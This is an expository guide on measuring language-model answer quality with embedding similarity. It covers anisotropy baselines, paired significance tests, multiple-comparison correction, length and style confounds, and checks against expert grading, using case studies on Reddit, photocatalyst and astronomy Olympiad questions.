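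*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) compared the methods on pairs of short answers that people had labelled. For "National Football League" and "the NFL", the cross-encoder gave 0.90, separate vectors 0.50 and BERTScore 0.43. The cross-encoder's scores agreed better with the human labels when the two answers shared some words (a rank correlation of 0.65 against 0.45 on the largest dataset). This advantage disappeared when they shared none (0.20 against 0.21).

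A cross-encoder's score can depend on the order of the two texts. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus got 0.09 for "11" followed by "eleven" and 0.89 for "eleven" followed by "11". Cosine similarity between separate vectors is the same in either order. An evaluator who uses a cross-encoder should score each pair in both orders and average the two scores. A cross-encoder's input limit also applies to both texts combined, so each answer gets about half of it.

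A cross-encoder should be fast enough for an evaluation, which has only one pair per question. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that a cross-encoder would need 65 hours for the nearly 50 million pairs in their 10,000-sentence example, which is more than 200 pairs per second. At that rate, 4,000 pairs would take about 20 seconds. Paragraphs take longer than sentences, but the job should still finish in minutes.

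### A 99% score on Reddit questions

RECOM, a benchmark by Krishnappa and colleagues, shows how much the score depends on the encoder. Its questions date from September 2025 and come from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions to the public. Each reference answer is a summary of the replies to a question, written by the language model Llama-3.1-8B rather than by an expert. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the four models tested, which Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

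To compute the similarity score, Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, a language model not trained to compare texts. The four models being scored had average cosines between 99.10% and 99.51%. Yet their answers shared few words with the references, averaging between 0.57% and 7.58% on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap.

Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models paraphrase the references extensively but preserve their meaning. One of their examples is the question "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?" The reference mentions the building of the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle, a lost Navy flight and a missing TV remote. Gemma-2-9B answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the reference doesn't mention, and scored 99.52%. They attribute the high score to the model identifying "unsolved mystery" as the core concept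 and giving a valid instance.

That may be a good answer, but it isn't a paraphrase of the reference. The alternative explanation is that averaged RoBERTa-large vectors give almost any two English texts a cosine near 0.99. Several results support this. For three of the four models, the lowest score among all 11,515 answers was between 97.8% and 98.2%. GPT-OSS-20B answered a question about common words at work with a bare list ("Hello, thanks, please" and so on), while the reference described the kinds of replies people had given. The two texts had a BLEU-1 of zero but a cosine of 97.95%. Parupudi's figure of 0.954 for random pairs is also relevant, though it comes from the smaller RoBERTa-base and from shorter texts.

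Krishnappa and colleagues also ran an entailment classifier, a model that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled 86% to 90% of the pairs "neutral" and found entailment in only 3% to 9%. If the answers were mostly paraphrases, entailment should have been much more common. The results don't support the paraphrase explanation, but they are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because a 50-word opinion can agree with a summary of many opinions without following from it.

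The BERTScore results also look less impressive after rescaling. The four models' F1 scores were between 83.3% and 84.8%. If Krishnappa and colleagues used the package's default settings, the baseline is about 83%, and the rescaled scores are only 1% to 10%. The Earhart answer, at 82.3%, would fall slightly below zero, making it no closer to its reference than two random web sentences are to each other.

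Krishnappa and colleagues also concluded from the narrow range of cosines that the models grasp the core concepts equally well. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B differ by only 0.31 percentage points, but the scores of single answers also vary little, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.27 points. The gap between the models is therefore about 1.4 standard deviations, almost as large as the 1.5 that the paper reports for ROUGE-1, another word-overlap measure. The encoder compressed the whole scale, including the differences between the models. Those differences could come from the length or style of the answers as easily as from their content.

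A direct test would score each answer against the reference answer to a different question. A score of 99.5% would mean very little if these mismatched pairs averaged 99%, but an average of 80% would make the paraphrase explanation much more plausible. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports this baseline.

### The mismatched-pair baseline

The baseline needs no new answers and no further runs of the encoder. In the Python code below, A holds the normalised embeddings of one model's answers and R those of the reference answers, with one row per question in the same order:

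```python
S = A @ R.T
n = len(S)
score = S.trace() / n
baseline = (S.sum() - S.trace()) / (n * (n - 1))
restated = (score - baseline) / (1 - baseline)
```

The table S contains the cosine similarity between every model answer and every reference answer. The diagonal holds the matched pairs and the other entries are mismatched, so 200 questions give 39,800 mismatched pairs. For very large test sets, a random sample is enough. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 random pairs to measure anisotropy in this way.

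The last line applies Zhang and colleagues' rescaling to whole-answer cosines. If a model scores 0.71, its rescaled score is 0.61/0.90 = 0.68 with a baseline of 0.10, but 0.16/0.45 = 0.36 with a baseline of 0.55. Ethayarajh only subtracts the baseline, which also works, but the maximum score then differs between encoders.

When the baseline is close to 1, the restated score becomes very sensitive to it. If RECOM's mismatched pairs averaged 0.985, Mistral-7B's 0.9951 would become 0.67 and Gemma-2-9B's 0.9920 would become 0.47. With a baseline of 0.992, the restated scores would be 0.39 and 0. So the evaluator should report the raw score and the baseline next to the restated score, and consider another encoder if the baseline is above 0.9.

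The mismatched pairs should come from the test set, because texts from one field resemble each other more than random web sentences do. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) measured the average cosine between any two texts in a collection of invoice data. It was 0.93 to 0.97 with averaged vectors from DeBERTa, a plain language model, and 0.3 to 0.5 with an encoder trained to compare texts. Even the lower range is far above the 0.018 that Parupudi measured for all-MiniLM-L6 on general sentences, though the encoders may differ. For a stricter baseline, the evaluator can pair answers only within a subfield, for example by comparing an answer about plasma instabilities with the references for other questions on that topic.

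Each model needs its own baseline, because a model that writes long, general answers may resemble every reference a little. Separate baselines can change the ranking of the models, which a shared baseline never does, and any change is worth investigating. If the evaluator scores each answer by its highest similarity to any of several reference answers, they must score the mismatched pairs the same way, or the baseline will be too low.

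The table S also gives the share of model answers that are closer to their own reference than to any other, a figure that doesn't depend on the encoder's scale. If this share is low, the score can hardly be used to match answers to their questions. A high share shows that the answers are on topic, but they can still be wrong.

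## Comparing models on the same questions

Two models almost never get the same similarity score. The evaluator has to work out whether the gap could be due to chance, and then whether it could be due to something other than better answers, such as a difference in answer length.

### The paired design

In a paired comparison, both models answer the same questions, and the evaluator scores both sets of answers against the same references with the same encoder. The evaluator then subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and analyses the differences. Some reference answers are easier to match than others, and the subtraction removes most of that variation because it affects both models.

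The gain depends on how strongly the two models' scores rise and fall together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose two models answer the same 70 questions, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.8. The differences in score on each question then have a standard deviation of 0.063, so the standard error of the average difference is 0.0076. If each model had answered a separate set of 70 questions, the standard error would be 0.0169. A gap of 0.02 between the average scores is 2.6 standard errors when the models answer the same questions and 1.2 when they answer different ones.

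Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the benefit of pairing for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For two models that solve about half the problems, pairing reduces the difference needed for significance at the usual 0.05 level from 11 percentage points to 8. The gain was smaller when Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013.

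Models can easily end up being scored on different questions by accident. In *Performance Assessment of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Seo, Kim and Yang (2025) gave four models 638 questions about depression and compared their answers with the original answers by cosine similarity. They excluded invalid answers, so the averages cover all 638 questions for the general models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but only 171 for PMC-LLaMA and 526 for BioGPT, the two biomedical models. The general models averaged 0.63 and 0.59, and the biomedical models 0.46 and 0.49.

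Seo and colleagues conclude that upgrading general models helps more than fine-tuning for biomedicine. They may be right about these four models, since leaving out a model's failures usually raises its score. But the expert answers to the 171 questions may be easier or harder to match than the rest, and the biomedical models also had a different prompt. A paired analysis would use only the questions that all four models answered and report the number of failures separately.

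### Fourteen questions about photocatalysts

*Materials Dual-Source Knowledge Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Local Large Language Models in Photocatalysts* (final version December 2025) is a good example for working through a paired comparison. Wataru Takahara and colleagues investigated whether retrieval would help a small model answer questions about metal sulfides that use light to produce hydrogen from water.

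Their document collection holds 740 experimental records and 20 papers. Templates turn each record into a few sentences describing details such as how the researchers made the material and how much hydrogen it produced. For each question, the system uses the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to retrieve ten passages from the records and ten from the papers. The language model summarises each set, then answers the question using both summaries.

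Experts from Akihiko Kudo's photocatalysis group wrote 14 questions, two more than in the preprint, and the reference answers came from domain experts too. The main model was Gemma-2-9B, a Google model small enough for a laptop. Takahara and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Gemma-2-27B with and without retrieval, and GPT-4o without it. They scored the answers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 again:

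| Model | Median cosine without retrieval | Median cosine with retrieval | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.0134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.0134 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.000122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | not tested | – |

Gemma-2-9B with retrieval scored higher than GPT-4o without retrieval (0.71 against 0.66, p = 0.042). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good.

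A further expert rated Gemma-2-9B's answers from 1 to 5. The median rating rose from 2 without retrieval to 3 with it (p = 0.007). The averages by question group, calculated from the published ratings, show where the gain came from:

| Question group | Questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about particular materials | 1–5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Partly specific, partly general | 6–7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
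| Causal explanations | 8–9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| General or abstract | 10–14 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Retrieval helped most when a question named a type of material, because the system could then find the matching records. For example, with retrieval, the answer about the compound AgGaS₂ gave concrete experimental conditions, and its rating rose from 2 to 4. Still, no answer got a 5, and only three got a 4. Ratings for answers to the general questions stayed near the bottom of the scale.

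Ratings on the two causal questions changed in opposite directions. Question 9 asks why it is difficult to split water with a single metal-sulfide particle. Review papers state the reasons outright, the model repeated them, and its rating rose from 1 to 3. Question 8 asks how forming a solid solution, a crystal in which two compounds share one lattice, affects hydrogen production. The model's rating on this question fell from 3 to 2.

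According to Takahara and colleagues, the papers rarely answer question 8 directly. They contain separate observations, such as how mixing changes the material's electronic bands or light absorption, which the model combined incorrectly. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one answer and one rater's score, which fell by one point. It is worth following up mainly because cosine similarity may not reflect this kind of error. With Gemma-2-27B, retrieval raised the cosine similarity on all 14 questions, including question 8, but no expert rated that model's answers, so nobody knows whether its explanation also improved.

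### The signed-rank test by hand

Takahara and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for all their comparisons. As *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, the test uses the direction and relative size of the differences and doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. That suits ratings from 1 to 5 as well as cosines. The published ratings are simple enough to run the test by hand:

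1. Subtract the rating without retrieval from the rating with it. Five questions gained 2 points, five gained 1, one lost 1 and three didn't change.
2. Drop the three zeros, which leaves 11 differences.
3. Rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign. The six differences of 1 point share ranks 1 to 6, so each gets 3.5. The five differences of 2 points share ranks 7 to 11, so each gets 9.
4. Add up the ranks of the gains (62.5) and of the losses (3.5).
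5. Take the smaller sum as the test statistic, W = 3.5.

If retrieval had no effect, each of the 11 differences would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely patterns. Of these, 14 are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so p = 14/2,048, or about 0.007.

A p-value doesn't show how large an improvement is. One common effect size for this test is the rank-biserial correlation, the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total. For the ratings it is (62.5 − 3.5)/66 = 0.89. It reaches 1 when every question that changed moved in the same direction, however small the changes were. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, two prompts each score 1.00 against a basic prompt, though one raised the average by 0.81 points and the other by only 0.48. Among the photocatalyst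 cosines, Gemma-2-27B has a correlation of 1 and the lowest p-value, but its median rose by 0.06, less than the medians of the two smaller models did.

The evaluator should therefore report the average difference in the units of the score, with an interval, which a bootstrap can provide. The computer draws 14 questions at random from the original 14, with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their differences. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For the expert ratings, the average gain is exactly 1 point, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5.

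Both methods assume that the questions are independent, but questions 1 to 5 all ask for "three important factors strongly affecting the activity for hydrogen evolution" and differ only in the material. These five questions also account for half of the total gain in ratings. If we average their rating differences and treat the result as a single question, the p-value rises from 0.007 to 0.047, so the improvement is only just significant at the 0.05 level.

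### Sampling several answers per question

A language model usually gives a different answer each time it gets the same question. Part of the difference between two models therefore depends on which answers the evaluator happened to draw. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the evaluator draws K answers to each of n questions and averages their scores, prediction noise shrinks and data noise stays the same:

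variance of the average difference = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Suppose the standard deviation of the per-question differences is 0.04 from data noise and 0.06 from prediction noise. With one answer per question, the total is 0.072, and the evaluator needs about 100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02. With five answers per question, the total falls to 0.048, and about 45 questions are enough. Extra model answers cost very little, while writing 55 more reference answers could take an expert several days.

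For HumanEval, Wang finds that averaging reduces the detectable difference in a paired test from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Prediction noise exceeds data noise in most of the paper's tests, but those tests mostly mark answers right or wrong. Similarity scores may vary less from one answer to the next, because two wordings of the same answer get similar embeddings. Ten answers to each of a handful of questions would be enough for a rough estimate of this variation.

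When a model answers each of 70 questions five times, the 350 scores are not independent observations. The simplest approach is to average each model's five scores per question and then compare the models on the 70 differences. An evaluator who keeps the answers separate should resample whole questions in the bootstrap, as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) does.

Repeated sampling also allows a check on the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. There is no true difference between them, so a sound procedure should report a difference only about 5% of the time.

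Takahara and colleagues compared one answer per question in each condition. A second run could have produced a better explanation for question 8, or a worse one for question 9.

### Correcting for several comparisons

When two models are equally good, a test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between them, and the chance of at least one such false result grows with the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations.

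Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, which brought that rate down to 4%. Holm correction is less severe but gives the same guarantee. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and it never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The photocatalyst study reports no correction. Its four main cosine comparisons would come out like this:

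| Comparison | Original p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B with and without retrieval | 0.000122 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B with and without retrieval | 0.0134 | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with and without retrieval | 0.0134 | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-9B with retrieval and GPT-4o | 0.042 | 0.168 | 0.042 |

All four differences remain significant under Holm, but only one does under Bonferroni. Because Holm offers the same protection against false positives, failing Bonferroni is not a good reason to reject the GPT-4o result. That result is fragile, though. It passes because its p-value is the largest of the four, and Holm multiplies the largest by 1. Adding one comparison with a higher p-value would double the adjusted value to 0.084.

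Takahara and colleagues made two such comparisons, testing on the same 14 questions whether retrieving 5 or 20 passages gave different cosines from retrieving 10. The p-values were 0.217 and 0.855. Including these comparisons in the Holm correction raises the adjusted p-value for GPT-4o to 0.126 and those for the two smaller models to 0.067. Leaving them out is reasonable because they were used to choose a setting, not to support a claim. But an evaluator who decides which comparisons to count after seeing the p-values can choose whether the results are significant, so the evaluation plan should specify which ones count.

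Correction for multiple comparisons can also make it impossible for a small test to reach significance. *Language Unalignability* (2026) compares methods across nine models, and with nine pairs the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁹, or 0.0039. After Holm correction for sixteen comparisons, even a perfectly consistent result could get no lower than 0.0625. The paper acknowledges this limit and reports effect sizes and intervals instead.

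For larger comparisons, Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether the models differ at all, such as the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question. The next step is to compare pairs of models, correcting for multiple comparisons. In the real six-model example, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after.

### Did the small model outperform GPT-4o?

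According to the abstract of the photocatalyst study, Gemma-2-9B with retrieval "outperformed GPT-4o". The only evidence for this is cosine similarity, because the expert rated only Gemma-2-9B's answers. The more careful claim in the body of the paper is that the small model's answers matched the expert references more closely than GPT-4o's did.

Only Gemma-2-9B was given the document summaries. GPT-4o might well have scored higher with the same summaries, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model is better at the subject. The result is still relevant to a laboratory that can't send its data to a cloud service, because its realistic choice is between a local model with documents and a cloud model without them.

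The scores without retrieval are another reason for caution. Four models of very different sizes scored between 0.63 and 0.67, with Gemma-2-27B slightly above GPT-4o. Perhaps none of the models knew much about metal sulfides, or perhaps the score depends mainly on vocabulary, which changes far more when retrieval is added than when a larger model is used.

Takahara and colleagues also do not make clear which text they embedded. They describe a response with retrieval as the question, the retrieved and summarised information, and the generated answer. A response without retrieval has only the question and the answer. In the methods section, they write that they embedded the responses. If that means the whole response, the retrieved summaries counted towards the score. Each summary could run to 512 tokens, well over the encoder's limit of 256 word pieces, so in some cases the encoder may have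 processed only the question and part of a summary. The higher cosine would then show that the system had found relevant documents, regardless of how the model used them. The supplement contains the expert answers and Gemma-2-9B's outputs, so anyone could rescore the generated answers alone.

Using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for both retrieval and scoring gives the models with retrieval a further advantage. The encoder selects the passages closest to the question. The reference answer is about the same topic, so those passages, and answers that borrow their wording, probably lie close to it as well. Rescoring all the answers with an unrelated encoder would show how much of the gap depends on sharing an encoder.

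The reference answers and most of the documents also come from the same research group. All 740 records and 16 of the 20 papers come from the Kudo group's experiments, and the group's members wrote the questions and acted as the domain experts. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching one group's phrasing and its view of which factors matter. That may suit a laboratory that wants an assistant for its own work, but it weakens any claim about photocatalysis in general.

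The expert ratings are the best evidence that retrieval improved the answers, but the rater may have known which answers used it. The rater compared responses with and without retrieval, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which was which. Removing the labels might not have been enough, because the answer to question 9 refers to "the text you provided". A blind comparison would need to remove such phrases and the retrieved summaries, and shuffle the order of the answers.

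Together, the ratings and cosines are reasonable evidence that retrieval helped Gemma-2-9B answer this group's questions. There is very little evidence that the model gave more correct answers than GPT-4o.

### Length

*CARE* (2026) compares a model for online mental-health support with three general models and finds significant differences on every similarity measure, with p-values close to zero even after Holm correction. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences, but they could still come from how the models write, since further training and retrieval both tend to change the length and style of a model's answers as well as their content.

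*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how length can distort a comparison. It examines methods that estimate how unsure a model is of its answer. A good method assigns more uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones, so testing it requires deciding which answers are right. Researchers often do this with an automatic measure, such as word overlap, BERTScore, cosine similarity with a pass mark, or a judge model.

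Several of these measures depended heavily on answer length. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its mark was −0.7 for BERTScore, −0.4 to −0.5 for cosine similarity, depending on the pass mark, and about zero for the judge model. Longer answers got lower marks probably because the questions were trivia with very short reference answers, so every extra word made the texts less alike. With a 300-word reference, a two-sentence answer might get the lower mark instead.

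Some of the uncertainty methods also depended on length, so the flaw in the marks biased the ranking. As a check, Santilli and colleagues included a baseline that simply treats longer answers as more uncertain. It competed well with real methods when answers were marked by word overlap or embeddings, but came last when they were marked by judge models. They also prove that the ranking is still right on average if a measure's errors are unrelated to the methods being compared, but is biased if the errors and the methods depend on the same thing.

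An encoder that gives higher scores to answers of a certain length doesn't bias a comparison between two specialised models if both write equally long answers. But if training has moved one model's answers closer to that length, its score will rise even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

Four people also marked 450 answers for the study. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the judge model and these markers was 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as among the markers themselves. Cosine similarity scored 0.47 to 0.50 when the pass mark was 0.4, and 0 when it was 0.9. The answers were short and factual, so these figures may not hold for paragraphs about science.

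The size of the length effect depends on the encoder. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average cosine similarity between different comments. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 for DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts. BGE is trained to compare texts, but its average still rose from 0.452 to 0.612. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

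The encoder in the photocatalyst study seems to be one of those less sensitive to length. Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare 490 paragraphs with paraphrases of various lengths. Similarity stayed high and flat until the lengths became very different. Foland could not rule out that the paraphrases at the extremes of length also differed in meaning. Ordinary differences in length are thus unlikely to explain the photocatalyst results, but including a summary of several hundred words in a response creates a larger than ordinary difference.

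Word count may also be an imperfect proxy for the real cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the problem arises when an encoder averages over a text whose meaning changes from sentence to sentence. If so, a 300-word answer that keeps to one mechanism should be affected less than an equally long answer that covers five.

### Style

There is much less evidence on style. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), language models imitated a particular author while writing from a summary of the content. Giving them five samples of the author's writing slightly raised their output's similarity to the author's real text, measured by both word overlap and embeddings. The paper suggests closer word choice and phrasing contributed, but reports no separate test of this.

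A model trained on a field's papers learns to write "photogenerated carriers" where a general model writes "electrons freed by light", and it may pick up the papers' way of ordering an explanation. The reference answer comes from someone who writes those papers, so it probably uses similar language. This shared wording partly reflects real expertise, because using the right term often requires knowing what it means. But a model can also use the right terms in a wrong explanation.

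### Controlling for both

The best way to control for length is to prevent models' answers from differing in length. The evaluator can give every model the same word limit and output format, set the token limit high enough that no answer is cut off, and report each model's median answer length. In the photocatalyst study, some answers without retrieval stopped mid-sentence, probably at the 512-token limit.

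If the lengths still differ, the evaluator can compare the models within groups of questions on which their answers were about equally long. With enough questions, the evaluator can use all the data by fitting a regression that predicts the difference in similarity on each question from the difference in log length. The intercept estimates the gap between answers of equal length. This estimate is unreliable when one model's answers are nearly always longer, because few pairs of answers are comparable in length.

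Liu and Shu propose a length-only placebo that needs no new embeddings. Their Reddit data seemed to show that conservative users' comments had grown more alike after 2022. When they replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, the placebo reproduced 81% of the apparent effect. To compare two models this way, an evaluator can pool both models' answers, replace each answer with one of similar word count from a different question, and score the replacement against the original question's reference answer. If the gap between the models remains, length probably accounts for much of it. The check is approximate because length may affect the scores of matched and mismatched answers differently.

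Subtracting the average embedding from every text is not a safe substitute. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment in which stories by writers with an AI-generated idea were more alike than stories by writers without one. When they subtracted the average and rescaled the vectors to length 1, the effect reversed with all three encoders. The AI-assisted stories had started closer to the average, so the subtraction left short vectors that were mostly noise, and the rescaling magnified them.

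To estimate the effect of style, the evaluator can have a separate language model rewrite the general model's answers in the style of the expert references, with instructions not to add, remove or correct anything. The rewriting model shouldn't see the reference for the question it is working on, and an expert should check a sample of the rewritten answers for changed facts. If the general model scores 0.63, the specialised model 0.71 and the rewritten answers 0.69, style can account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two models.

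Retrieval systems allow an even simpler control. The evaluator asks the model the original question but gives it passages retrieved for a different one. These passages supply the field's vocabulary and phrasing but mostly not the facts that the answer needs. If the score rises almost as much as it does with the right passages, the model has mainly learned to sound like the documents. The photocatalyst questions would suit this test well, but questions 1 to 5 are so alike that the swapped passages would have to come from outside that group.

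## Checking the score against expert judgement

To find out whether answers with higher scores are right more often, the evaluator needs experts to grade some of the answers, and then has to compare the grades with the similarity scores. A word limit or a rewriting test can rule out length or style as the cause of a higher score, but neither shows whether the score tracks correctness. A published correlation from another test is a poor substitute because, as Oliva and colleagues point out, researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with different correlation measures and with human judgements of varying quality.

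### Grading a sample

The experts should grade every model's answers to the same randomly chosen questions. With four models and 50 questions, they would grade 200 answers. If the evaluator instead picks the answers with the highest and lowest similarity scores, the scores will appear to agree with the experts more than they do, because the difficult answers in the middle of the range are missing.

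Two experts grade each answer as right, partly right or wrong. They shouldn't know which model wrote it, how similar it is to the reference answer or how the other expert graded it. In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024), for example, two liver specialists graded answers about hepatitis C without seeing each other's grades or knowing which version of the system had produced an answer. They disagreed on 5% of the answers and settled those by discussion.

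The evaluator should report how well the experts agree, because their disagreement limits how closely any score can match their grades. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) explains that even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with noisy human grades. If two experts' grades correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, the highest expected correlation between a metric and one expert's grades is √0.64 = 0.8. With the average of both experts' grades, the limit rises to about 0.88. A correlation of 0.6 is a better result when the limit is 0.8 than when it is close to 1.

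### Item-level and model-level correlation

To compute item-level correlation, the evaluator correlates similarity scores with expert grades within each model's answers, then averages the results across models. For model-level correlation, the evaluator first averages each model's scores and grades, then correlates these averages across models. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied these and other groupings to 32 metrics and found that the choice of grouping changes how the metrics rank. A paper that reports a "correlation with experts" should therefore state which kind it used.

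When the grades are only right or wrong, a third measure, the AUC, is easier to interpret. It is the percentage of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher similarity score, with each tie counting as half. A score that carries no information about correctness gets 50%, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong answer gets 100%.

These measures can disagree completely. In this invented example, three models answer four questions. Each cell gives the cosine similarity and whether the experts marked the answer right (✓) or wrong (✗):

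| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average cosine | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 ✓ | 0.66 ✗ | 0.60 ✗ | 0.54 ✗ | 0.60 | 25% |
| B | 0.65 ✗ | 0.71 ✓ | 0.65 ✗ | 0.59 ✓ | 0.65 | 50% |
| C | 0.70 ✓ | 0.76 ✓ | 0.70 ✗ | 0.64 ✓ | 0.70 | 75% |

The model-level correlation is 1, because the share of right answers rises by 25 percentage points for each 0.05 rise in average cosine. But within each model, right and wrong answers have the same average cosine. The item-level correlation is therefore 0, and the score ranks a right answer above a wrong one exactly half the time.

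This could happen if the better models also wrote more like the experts, which would raise the cosine similarity of both their right and wrong answers. The averages would then rank these three models correctly, but because of their style rather than their accuracy. A specialised model that had learned the field's style but not its content could also score 0.70.

A comparison of models can still be valid when the item-level correlation is low, because averaging over hundreds of answers cancels random errors. But the score is then too unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer is right.

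The evaluator should also calculate the right-above-wrong rate separately for each model. Pooling all twelve answers in the table gives 61%, although the rate within every model is 50%. The pooled figure is higher because it includes pairs of answers from different models, so it also reflects differences between the models. Differences between questions can also distort the rate if some questions are both easier to answer and easier to match. To avoid this, the evaluator can compare only answers to the same question. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) mentions studies that similarly check whether a metric agrees with human preferences between two outputs for the same input.

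### How well encoders separate right from wrong

*From Small to Large* (2026) provides pooled rates for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder from the photocatalyst study. Twelve models answered 2,576 medical exam questions without seeing the answer choices, and a judge model marked the answers. An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 49. Accepted answers had a higher cosine similarity to the stored answer than rejected ones in 87% of pairs. But the stored answers averaged only 3.4 words, and plain word overlap did almost as well, at 84%.

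In another part of the study, the models saw only the answer choices and had to reconstruct the question, which averaged 82 words. The rate for the cosine fell to 73%. The task had also changed, so the extra length may not fully explain the drop. Still, 82 words is much closer than 3.4 to the length of an expert's paragraph.

Average scores for right and wrong answers can hide how much the two groups overlap. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether language models recognise particular people. Responses that a judge model accepted had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the reference text, while those it rejected averaged 0.80. With more than 120,000 responses, chance does not explain the gap, but the two groups overlapped so much that no pass mark could separate them.

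The results also depend on the encoder and its settings. In *SEFORA* (2026), people rated the similarity of comments on student essays. Their ratings correlated at less than 0.3 with BERTScore and with the cosines from two small encoders, MiniLM and MPNet. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a phrase describing the text in front of each comment. Similarity ratings should be easier for an encoder to match than ratings of correctness. A team that tries several encoders and phrases on its graded sample should check the best combination on fresh answers, because the best of many attempts will look better than it really is.

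### The astronomy Olympiad questions

Lama and colleagues compared general and specialised models on open scientific questions, which is close to the case this method is meant for. They collected 300 free-response questions from the US astronomy Olympiad exams of 2017 to 2026, of which 204 are text only and 96 include an image. Many require a derivation or calculation, such as finding the radius of an "atom" in which only gravity binds an electron to a neutron.

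Fourteen models answered each question once, though those that can't process images answered only the 204 text questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then graded each answer, using the question and the reference answer. It gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one. A model's correctness is its average mark.

Lama and colleagues compared these marks with four similarity measures on the text questions. Cosine similarity correlated with correctness at 0.66 and BERTScore at −0.11. The other two measures use word overlap. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share, correlated at 0.68, and BLEU at −0.60. So the encoder did no better than ROUGE-L, one of the simple measures it is supposed to improve on.

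These are model-level correlations, and 14 models are not many. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.20 to 0.88. The results for single models are more informative. Ten models answered only the text questions, so their scores are directly comparable:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.619 | 0.26 |
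| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.68 |
| AstroSage 70B (specialised) | 0.600 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.599 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.591 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.589 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.573 | 0.03 |
| AstroSage 8B (specialised) | 0.531 | 0.10 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B (specialised) | 0.522 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.516 | 0.02 |

Llama 3.1 70B has the highest cosine similarity of all 14 models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has more than twice its correctness. The specialised AstroSage 70B scores slightly above GPT-OSS 120B on cosine but has only half its correctness. A team that relied on the cosine would wrongly conclude that its specialised model was slightly better than the general one.

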